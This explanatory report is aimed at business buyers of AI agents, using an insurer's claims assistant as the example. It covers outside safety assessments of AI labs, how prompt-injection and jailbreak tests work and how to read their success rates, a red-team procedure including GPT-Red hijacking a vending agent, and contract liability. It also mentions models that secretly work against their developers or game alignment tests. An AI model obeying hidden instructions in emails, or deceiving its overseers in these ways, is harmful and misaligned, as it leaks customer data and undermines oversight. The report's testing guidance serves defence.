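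Fewer redactions wouldn't necessarily mean more openness. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier review but removed nothing from it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That review relied only on a risk report that Anthropic had written. The October team saw far more material, so there was more to redact.

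### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. Two of them published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the other two projects.

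| Assessor | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, including AI that speeds up AI research | Six people, similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Redactions, no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Redactions; conditions on using what employees say |
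| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, a handful of models, selected tests and records | Redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, with records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers placed at OpenAI | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

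Alignment here means that a model pursues the goals its developers intended, and reinforcement learning is training by reward.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request to see more. But Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings, including those the public won't see, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

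The rules on talking to staff are tighter. According to the account Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for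 such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Von Arx has the better argument on this point. An employee who thinks a safety test was rushed is unlikely to repeat that criticism once the company is in the conversation. The insurer would face the same problem if its vendor's sales manager sat in on every call with the engineers. Still, OpenAI admitted outsiders voluntarily, and the published terms at least let readers judge how far to trust the reports.

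Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which is that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A laboratory's models may do well on alignment tests only because training taught them to game the tests. Even an assessor with full access and no redactions would have to rely on judgment. An accountant checking whether 25 software changes had a reviewer doesn't have this difficulty, because that question is much easier to answer.

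### From the laboratory to the claims inbox

Little of this work bears directly on the insurer's assistant. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use. The assistant consists of a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and the assessors examine mainly the model. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, warned at a conference that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the harness. The insurer's vendor wrote the assistant's harness, and OpenAI's assessors will not examine it.

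Apollo is also asking a different question, which is whether models secretly work against their developers. A perfectly loyal model could still obey the instructions in white text. A clean report from Apollo would be good news about a danger that could matter to every customer, but it would not change the insurer's estimate of successful email attacks.

An audit of how a laboratory protects its customers' data would be much more useful to the insurer. Brundage and colleagues include theft of user data among the risks to audit, but such theft isn't the stated subject of any of OpenAI's four pilots. The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models matters less to buyers than to the public, because buyers use released models.

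Delays in publishing findings could matter more. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is normal for security flaws, since early publication helps attackers, but it also means that customers may use a flawed model for weeks after the laboratory learns of the flaw.

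The evaluator that knows most about companies like the insurer may also be the least independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that the consulting company Accenture will test models and safeguards, drawing on its knowledge of how businesses use AI. Accenture earns money by helping those businesses deploy AI, so a damning report could hurt its sales. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic lists financial independence from the laboratory among the requirements for an evaluator, but acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work.

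The insurer could use the better terms for an audit of its own vendor. If twelve customers shared a $60,000 test of the claims assistant, each would pay $5,000, and the tester would work for them. The tester would need the current system prompt, a copy of the product with its usual tools, and permission to tell all twelve customers what the vendor had refused to show. The report would name the model and settings it applied to. A vendor might refuse the audit for good reasons, such as protecting other customers' data, but a vendor that expected to fail would have the strongest motive to refuse.

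## How vendors test resistance to attack and how to read the results

A buyer can learn little from certificates about how the claims assistant would react to white text in an email. Attack tests measure this directly, and model providers publish the results in their system cards. These results are easy to misread. Anthropic's published attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 alone range from 0% to 72.5%. They can all be correct, because the tests differed in where the agent worked, how many times the attacker could try and which protections were on.

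### How a prompt-injection test works

The tester first builds a scenario with an agent, a task, some tools and a place where an attacker could hide text. For the claims assistant, the scenario could include a test mailbox, a database of invented customers and a request to answer the latest email. The tester then sets the attacker a goal, such as getting another customer's address into the draft, and decides what the attacker controls, in this case the body of one email. After the agent runs, the tester checks whether the attacker reached the goal.

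Where possible, a program should do this check by looking at what the agent did, because an agent can follow a hidden instruction and then write a summary that doesn't mention it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes such a program for tests in a web browser. Anthropic also chose test pages on which the agent always sees the attack, since a model could otherwise score well by not reading far enough to reach it.

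In a fixed test, every model faces the same list of attacks, so the test is easy to repeat and the results are easy to compare. In an adaptive test, the attacker watches how the model reacts and rewrites the attack. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can create a false sense of security, because a model may withstand known attacks and still fail against new ones. Some tests combine the two approaches. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, practices on older Claude models in a set of coding scenarios, then attacks the newest model in the same scenarios without having practiced on it.

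Test results also depend on the attacker's skill. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. During training, GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it made another model fail, and the other models earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. OpenAI then had GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1 in the same set of new scenarios. The humans succeeded in 13% of them and GPT-Red in 84%. A buyer who saw only the human result would have underestimated how often a stronger attacker could succeed.

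Testers also choose how many attempts to allow and whether to switch the safeguards on. A test with the safeguards off measures the model alone, while a test with them on comes closer to measuring a product, if the product has the same safeguards.

### Tests of misuse by the user

System cards also report jailbreak tests, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get forbidden help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model refuses a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. In a second test, the attacker can adjust its approach over several messages, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

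These results matter to the public and to the model provider, but less to the insurer, whose claims handlers have no reason to ask for help with weapons. A good score on one kind of test also doesn't imply a good score on the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But as a coding and computer-use agent without extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared it with.

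Jailbreaks are harder to score because someone has to judge whether an answer is dangerous. According to SecurityWeek, when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from that model and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Independent researchers regularly publish new jailbreaks of commercial models, so a company that opens a chatbot to the public should expect some users to jailbreak it.

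Tests of direct prompt injection resemble both kinds, because the attacker is a user but the target is the vendor's instructions. They would become important if the insurer offered its assistant to customers on its website.

### The shared test behind the headlines

Several providers report results from a fixed test that Gray Swan built with AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The test grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. Contestants wrote hidden instructions meant to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. For the test, Gray Swan removed duplicate attacks and kept those that worked on several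 models.

The usual headline figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts:

| Model | Early 2026 set (1,130 attacks) | Larger 2026 set (about 1,800 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
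| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The two figures for Opus 5 come from different versions of the test. Anthropic reported 2.0% in July 2026, when the test had 28 scenarios. In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic used a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Opus 5 scored 4.8%. The 8.5% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra comes from nearly the same version, with 1,810 attacks instead of 1,804. Readers can therefore reasonably compare the 8.5% with the 4.8%, but not with the 2.0%.

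The safeguards differed, though. OpenAI had Astra's switched on, while Gray Swan tested the Claude models with the classifiers that block dangerous subjects but without Anthropic's defenses against prompt injection. Opus 5's lead over Astra is therefore probably real, and could be larger if both had all their protections.

Small gaps between models' scores mean little. If all 37 scenarios count equally, one scenario in which the attacker always succeeds adds 2.7 percentage points to a model's score. Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash are practically tied, and two difficult scenarios could account for the whole difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The Gemini figure comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Google, so a buyer of a Gemini product should ask Google for its own results.

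Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred when the agent operated a graphical interface, looking at the screen and clicking like a person. The attack success rate there was 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when the agent used software tools. The insurer's assistant searches records and saves drafts through tools, so the 0.0% rate is the closest match. If the vendor connected it to an old claims program by letting it click through the screens, the 4.1% rate would be more relevant.

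Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9. According to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Section 5.2 of the new system card covers prompt injection. A buyer whose vendor has switched to Fable 5.2 should use the figures from that section.

The vendor may not use a flagship model. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work. Drafting replies to claims is work of this kind. The choice within a model family can matter a great deal. On the early 2026 set, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, but 43.9% against Luna, a less capable version. The insurer should find out exactly which model its assistant uses before reading these tables.

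### Six figures for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the result depends on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct injections written by GPT-Red, per attempt | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's own indirect tests, per attempt | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan, early 2026 set, one attempt | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan, early 2026 set, 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, larger 2026 set, 15 attempts | 27.0% |
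| Instructions on a simulated message board | 52% |

The lowest figure, 0.05%, comes from a test in which the model had an advantage, because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The highest, 52%, comes from a test that OpenAI revised several times to provoke this behavior. In that test, an agent with a browsing task came across a message board that urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. A marketing department could accurately quote the lower figure, and a competitor could accurately quote the higher one.

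The safest version of GPT-5.6 differs from test to test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the results of OpenAI's own indirect tests as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the most resistant. On Gray Swan's outside test, Luna was the least resistant by a wide margin. Gray Swan's test is probably the better guide for a buyer choosing a version, because its attacks came from many people who were free to try anything.

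OpenAI's tests also show more progress than Gray Swan's. On OpenAI's indirect tests, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's larger set, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, since one counts single attempts and the other counts 15. But the gap is about what one would expect if some of the improvement is specific to the attacks OpenAI trains against.

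### Why one rate cannot be scaled up

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, where *p* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. It assumes that *p* is the same for every attempt and that the attempts are independent.

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, shows why this can go wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan test:

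| Attempts | Reported | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula fits fairly well for ten attempts and badly for a hundred, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For example, if the attacker could never succeed in 37% of scenarios and had a 7.5% chance per attempt in the other 63%, the average success rate would be 4.7% for one attempt (0.63 × 7.5%), 34% for ten (0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰)) and almost exactly 63% for a hundred. All three are very close to the reported figures.

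The real scenarios presumably don't fall into just two groups, and other mixtures would fit too. But any mixture of easy and hard scenarios makes the attack success rate over many attempts lower than the formula predicts from the average. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the early 2026 set, the 3.1% rate for one attempt would likewise become 38% for 15 independent attempts, but the reported figure was 20.0%.

This is limited reassurance for the insurer, whose one assistant may belong to either the easy group or the hard one. In the simple version, an attacker who sent a hundred emails would either almost certainly succeed or certainly fail, so the 63% would describe neither case. Only a test of the insurer's own assistant can show which group it is in.

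The same table can also give two different attack success rates. In Anthropic's July coding test, Shade made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in about 45 of the 8,000 attempts, or 0.56%, but those successes were spread over 13 of the scenarios, or 32.5%. The rate per attempt is a better guide to the risk from a thief who sends one email to each of a thousand companies, while the rate per scenario is better for a thief who wants a particular insurer's data and can keep trying for a month.

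### The setting matters as much as the model

VentureBeat summarizes the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, every attack failed, even after 200 attempts and without safeguards. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The test was probably less precise than the decimals imply. Anthropic's later card for Opus 5 describes a test of graphical interfaces with only 14 scenarios, and eight out of 14 is 57.1%. If the February test was the same size, the true rate over a wider range of similar tasks could be from about 30% to 80%. The difference from the 0% in coding is still far too large to be due to chance.

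The ranking of models can also change from one setting to another. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection test. In the July card's browser tests without safeguards, professional attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 but 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, which had the worse Gray Swan result. A buyer who used Gray Swan scores to choose between the two for a browser agent would have picked the more vulnerable model.

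With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browser attack worked against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, even assuming that real attacks resemble the test attacks. The attackers had ten attempts per scenario and had developed their attacks against an older model.

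The safeguards were also part of Anthropic's own product. They combine probes, which check incoming text for hidden instructions, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. A vendor that builds its own software around Opus 5 may have neither. If the insurer's vendor can't name an equivalent protection, the insurer should start from the July card's figure for Opus 5 without these safeguards, which is 3.70% per attempt.

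### When a safeguard weakens another defense

The rates in Anthropic's coding test rose sharply between July and September 2026, although the models had the same names:

| Model, with extended reasoning and without probes | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Mythos 5 (July) and Fable 5 (September) | 0.45% of attempts, 8 of 40 scenarios | 9.70% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
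| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% of attempts, 7 of 40 scenarios | 0.3% of attempts, 7 of 40 scenarios |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. For the September card, Anthropic left on the misuse classifiers, which route flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In July, Opus 4.8 had been much easier to hijack in this test, with 7.03% of attempts succeeding. So a safeguard against misuse may have made the system more vulnerable to prompt injection by routing requests to a less resistant model.

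This explanation isn't certain. Fable 5's 9.70% is higher than Opus 4.8's 7.03%, although Opus 4.8 reached 17.44% when it answered without extended reasoning. A tougher attacker could also have raised the rates, but Sonnet 5's rate should then have risen too. On Gray Swan's shared test, Anthropic did not find that attacks succeeded more often when Opus 4.8 took over. Attackers succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs in which Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5.1, and in four of the 5,471 runs in which Fable 5.1 gave the answer.

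An ordinary claims email will rarely set off a cybersecurity classifier. But if the vendor's software retries refused requests on an older model, an attacker could try to trigger that switch by adding a few lines of code to the email. The vendor should therefore test the older model as thoroughly as the main one.

### Old tests and friendly tests

Fixed tests become less useful as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting Gray Swan's earlier benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its own prompt-injection tests for the same reason. If a vendor still advertises 99% on a test from 2025, the score may be accurate, but the test may no longer separate good models from mediocre ones.

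New attacks restore the difference for a while. Opus 5's rate more than doubled when Gray Swan enlarged its set of attacks, and Sol's rose from 20.0% to 27.0%. The insurer shouldn't read these increases as a decline in either model, but they do suggest that a rate measured in July understated the risk from attacks invented by September.

Gray Swan keeps the attacks that worked on several models. These are stronger than what a random criminal would send, so the rates overstate how often such a criminal would succeed. The rates also understate the risk from a patient attacker, because contestants developed the attacks against other models and nobody has tailored them to the model under test. Models that contestants attacked directly tend to look worse, so Anthropic now leaves them out of its comparison. In July, Anthropic warned that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable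 for this reason.

Vendors choose which tests to run and which to publish, and even honest testers make mistakes. Gray Swan found that it had mislabeled some runs in earlier Anthropic system cards as "without thinking" when the models had been reasoning at length. Anthropic published the correction.

These tests differ more from the buyer's own system than from one another. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages measure how often attempts succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product. The insurer's assistant has a different system prompt and tools, and it handles emails from real customers. A 1% success rate that could be harmless when the assistant can open only the sender's record could be ruinous when it can open every file.

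### Why vendors should publish anyway

A published attack success rate is still much better than a promise of "industry-leading safeguards", because it commits the vendor to a number that others can dispute and buyers can track. On the early 2026 set, the rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The test was the same for both, so the drop is good evidence of improvement, even if neither number predicts what will happen at the insurer.

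Publishing test results does have drawbacks. A vendor that reports a 5% attack success rate can look worse than one that reports nothing, so honest vendors may lose customers to silent ones. Vendors may also train their models on whatever test gets the most attention. A model can also score better by doing less, since an assistant that ignores every request in an email is very hard to hijack. OpenAI says it checked for this and found that training against GPT-Red had not made its models less capable or more likely to refuse ordinary requests. Every vendor should report its attack results together with results on capability and refusals.

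Attackers learn little from a published attack success rate, as long as the vendor keeps the wording of successful attacks private until it has fixed them. Buyers can also make honest reporting less of a disadvantage for vendors by treating a missing result as a bad one. If two vendors offer similar assistants and only one publishes a rate, the buyer should ask the other for its results before comparing prices.

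The most useful cards break the results down. VentureBeat praises the Opus 4.8 card for reporting each setting separately, because the figures differed roughly tenfold. A single average would have hidden that the browser was the dangerous setting.

### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a bounty in which participants attacked the newest model directly. When the Opus 5 card appeared in July 2026, Anthropic was still setting up that model's bounty, so the coding results in the card came from an attacker that had practiced only on older models.

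Bounties find attacks that a vendor's own staff would not think of, and they continue after the product is on sale. But they rarely give a success rate, because nobody counts the failed attempts. If a vendor says its bounty produced no reports, the reason could be a secure product, a reward as low as $200 or rules that excluded the most vulnerable feature. The insurer should ask how many people took part, what the vendor paid and whether participants could attack the finished assistant or only the model.

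### The buyer's own red team

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would. OpenAI's attack on a vending machine run by an AI agent in its office is a good example for buyers, because the target was a working product whose exact design the attacker did not know. The attacker, GPT-Red, received a description of the system and practiced on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent used. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceling another customer's order.

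The agent failed completely, but the attack did not push the price below $0.50, the lowest the system allowed. A fixed limit like this can hold even when the model does whatever the attacker wants. If the owner had set the minimum at 80% of the purchase price, the first two attacks would hardly have been worth attempting.

The insurer could follow the same procedure with a copy of its assistant and a database of invented customers. The work would go roughly like this:

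1. The claims manager lists the outcomes that would hurt most, such as another customer's address in a draft, a false promise of payment or a reply to a stranger's email account.
2. The tester gets the log of the assistant's searches and drafts, and has perhaps two days for each goal to write an email, watch what happens and improve it.
3. The tester repeats each successful email 20 times, because an attack that works once may be a fluke.
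4. The insurer sends 200 honest emails with ordinary requests, to find out whether the assistant still does its job.
5. After the vendor has made changes, the tester repeats the old attacks and writes new ones, since the vendor may have blocked only the exact wording.

The report should state how many goals the tester reached, how many attempts each took and which records the assistant opened. A success in the third email is much more worrying than one in the 150th, because the insurer might notice 149 strange emails. TechRepublic advises testing uploads, connected services and search functions as well as the model. For the insurer, this includes testing photographs and PDF files, where a claimant can hide text as easily as in the email itself.

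The insurer needs written permission from the vendor before running a red-team test, and the vendor may need permission from the laboratory, because the test looks just like a real attack and could get the account suspended. The test must also avoid systems that other customers use.

A week without a successful attack would be weaker evidence of security than it seems. Human testers missed most of the weaknesses that GPT-Red found in GPT-5.1, so one person may find nothing even if the assistant is vulnerable. GPT-Red is not for sale, but other automated attackers are, and criminals can build their own. A successful attack is much easier to interpret, because the insurer then has an email that hijacks its own assistant and can resend it after every update to check whether the attack still works.

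## Contracts, insurance and who bears the loss

If an attack succeeds despite testing, the contracts largely determine who pays for the damage. A buyer that gets its AI through an application vendor has a contract only with that vendor. The vendor has its own contract with the AI laboratory, often on the laboratory's standard terms, and is unlikely to promise the buyer much that it can't recover from the laboratory. Those standard terms therefore affect the buyer even though it never signs them.

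### Three sets of standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on June 17, 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. Google Cloud's general terms (2025) are dated October 13, 2025, and Google Cloud lists no change to liability in its updates from February to June 2026. The details for OpenAI come from its May 2025 Services Agreement. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI has since replaced that agreement with a version dated January 1, 2026, which has the same liability cap and 30-day deletion rule.

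| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customer data | No | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | Only with the customer's permission or instruction |
| Deletion | On request, except backups and legal duties | Within 30 days of the contract's end, with exceptions | Prompts kept only as long as needed to answer, unless Google suspects abuse |
| Audit | Nothing in the main terms | Latest audit report, once a year on request | Nothing in the main terms |
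| Uptime | No promise | No figure; the service must match its documentation | Separate service-level agreements |
| Notice before a service ends | 30 days to end the contract | Notice of any update that materially reduces the service | 12 months to end a service, with exceptions |
| Copyright claims | Covered, no cap | Covered, no cap | Covered, no cap |
| Cap on most other claims | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

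Providers make clear promises about training on customer data, and Google Cloud's promise also covers fine-tuning. But if a provider broke its promise, the customer's claim would normally fall under the same liability cap as any other claim.

Google's twelve months' notice is not guaranteed. Google Cloud can shorten it to avoid a "substantial economic or material technical burden", and doesn't have to give any notice if it offers a similar replacement, which a newer model would probably be. It can also end the whole cloud contract for convenience with 30 days' notice. Anthropic can end its contract with a vendor on the same terms, so the contract could end before the 60 days' notice it promises for retiring a model is over.

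The main contracts set no deadline for a provider to report a breach of its own systems. All three companies leave the handling of personal data to a separate addendum, although they require customers to report account break-ins promptly. EU data protection law requires a supplier that processes personal data to tell its customer of a breach "without undue delay", and the customer then usually has 72 hours to tell the authorities. If the laboratory takes three days to tell the vendor and the vendor takes another three to tell the insurer, the insurer learns of the breach after six days. The insurer should ask the vendor for a fixed limit, such as 48 hours, and for the same limit in the vendor's contract with the laboratory.

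A service-level agreement rarely covers the cost of an outage either, because the usual remedy is a credit on a later bill. Suppose the insurer pays $7,500 a month and gets a 10% credit after a day without the assistant. The credit is worth $750, but temporary staff for the day might cost $6,000. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of suspending its service. It may suspend the service if the law forbids it to continue, as with the models it had to withdraw in June 2026, or if continuing would become much more expensive.

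### Who answers for what the model does

Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI don't promise that a model will give correct answers or resist hidden instructions. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and requires customers to warn their own users to check factual statements. Google Cloud describes generative AI as emerging technology that may produce inaccurate output and isn't designed to meet a customer's regulatory obligations. OpenAI does guarantee that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but this helps a customer only if the documentation includes a promise about the behavior that went wrong. Microsoft, for example, falsely stated that Copilot's code interpreter had no network traffic, and a customer with such a guarantee could base a claim on a statement like that.

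The terms for agents put even more responsibility on the customer. The latest version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), dated November 13, makes customers responsible for the actions that OpenAI's agents take for them and the content those agents share. It also requires customers to supervise the agents, set limits and review what they do. According to ConductAtlas, Google extended its list of forbidden uses in October 2026 to cover customers' AI agents.

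The large exception is the copyright indemnity, under which the provider defends the customer against someone else's claim and pays what the court awards. Anthropic covers claims about its outputs and its training data. OpenAI covers outputs unless, for example, the customer switched off safety features, altered the text or combined it with another company's product. Google Cloud covers outputs only from services on its list. Providers can afford this promise better than one about leaks, because they chose the training data and can prepare one defense for thousands of customers. But it is worth little to the insurer, whose letters about car damage are unlikely to lead to copyright suits.

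In return, customers indemnify the providers against risks that are much closer to a data leak. A vendor on Anthropic's terms must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to data the vendor or its users submitted. OpenAI and Google Cloud have similar clauses for customers' data and applications. The liability cap doesn't apply to these indemnities, so if a policyholder sues the provider over a leaked record, the vendor may have to pay the provider's lawyers without limit, while the provider's own liability to the vendor is capped at a year's fees. Under Anthropic's terms, at least, the vendor is excused to the extent that the provider itself broke the law or the contract.

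### What a large buyer can change

Google Cloud says its online terms don't apply to customers who signed a separate offline agreement. Anthropic also has a version of its *Commercial Terms of Service* for US federal buyers, and an older federal version of OpenAI's terms seems to fix the company's usage policies at the start of the contract. This concession is useful because Anthropic and Google can change most of their ordinary terms with 30 days' notice.

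The terms private companies have negotiated are mostly confidential. A buyer with JPMorgan's bargaining power could reasonably ask for a higher cap on data breaches, often called a "super-cap", and for a clause that counts the cost of notifying customers as direct damage. That clause matters because the standard terms exclude indirect losses, and lawyers can argue for months about which costs are indirect. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement already lifts that exclusion when OpenAI breaches its security obligations or leaks confidential information. The twelve-month cap still applies except in cases such as gross negligence or willful misconduct, and ConductAtlas quotes the same exception from the January 2026 version.

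A midsized insurer can't negotiate with a large AI laboratory, and may not even be the laboratory's customer. It has a better chance with the software company that sells the assistant, which may have only twenty customers and wouldn't want to lose one.

Other buyers will also learn little from disputes under these terms. Anthropic and OpenAI send most of these disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so there may be few public rulings on whether the liability caps are enforceable.

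### An invented case: 10,000 leaked records

Suppose an update turns images back on in drafts and the insurer skips the test email afterwards. The assistant's account can also still open every customer's file. Over a weekend, a series of hostile emails causes the assistant to leak the names, addresses and bank details of 10,000 customers.

The insurer's costs come to $200 a record, or $2 million:

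- $400,000 for investigators and lawyers
- $100,000 for notices to customers
- $300,000 for a telephone line and fraud monitoring
- $1.2 million in compensation

The insurer pays the vendor $90,000 a year, and the vendor copied the laboratory's twelve-month liability cap into its own contract. If the insurer can show that the vendor broke a promise, it recovers at most $90,000, or 4.5% of its costs. A cheap assistant with wide access leaves the buyer with the largest share of the loss, because the cap depends on the price of the service while the damage depends on how many records the assistant could open.

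The laboratory probably pays nothing. It never promised that the model would resist hidden instructions, and it can argue that it disclosed nothing to a stranger, because the model returned its text to the vendor, whose software sent it on. Even if the vendor proved a breach, it could recover no more than the fees it had paid, perhaps $300,000 to cover all twenty of its customers. If the same update exposed all twenty, the vendor could owe them $1.8 million and might go bankrupt before paying.

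The insurer, which normally sells insurance, has also bought some. Its cyber policy pays up to $1 million after the first $250,000. The table shows who ends up paying, assuming that any money from the vendor goes to the insurer first:

| | Standard cap, policy pays | Standard cap, policy excludes AI | Tenfold cap, policy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Application vendor | $90,000 | $90,000 | $900,000 |
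| Company that sold the cyber policy | $1,000,000 | $0 | $850,000 |
| The insurer | $910,000 | $1,910,000 | $250,000 |

The customers have signed no contract with the vendor or the laboratory, so the caps don't bind them and they could sue any of the three companies. Most will go to the insurer because it is the only one they have heard of. Compensation averages $120 per customer. A customer who loses $5,000 to a thief may have to prove that the bank details came from this leak. Those who only spend an evening changing their account details will probably never claim. The $2 million doesn't include these losses.

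A higher cap also gives the vendor more reason to prevent the leak. Suppose that restricting the record search and checking every update would cost the vendor $10,000 a year for this customer and lower the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 0.2%. The work would save the vendor an expected $1,620 a year under the standard cap (1.8% of $90,000) and $16,200 under the tenfold cap, so it is worth doing only under the higher cap. The vendor will want a higher fee in return, but the insurer could pay the full $10,000 and still gain, because the work reduces the expected total loss by $36,000.

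### Insurance companies write AI out of old policies

Until recently, many insurance policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy could cover a data breach that involved AI, and a technology liability policy could cover a software error. Insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, sometimes by covering it but more often by excluding it.

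The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) is a one-page form, CG 40 48, that insurers can add to a general liability policy from January 2026. The office, which belongs to the analytics company Verisk, writes wording that much of the industry adopts. The form removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, when it arises out of generative AI. A companion form, CG 35 08, does the same for bodily injury and property damage in policies for products and completed work. A third, CG 40 47, removes cover for all of these harms from a general liability policy, as Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes.

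All three forms are optional, so buyers have to check their own policies. Verisk reported great interest from insurers before the launch. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that insurers have since moved from "discussing to implementing" such exclusions. *What construction companies should know*, from the broker Gallagher, reports that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies.

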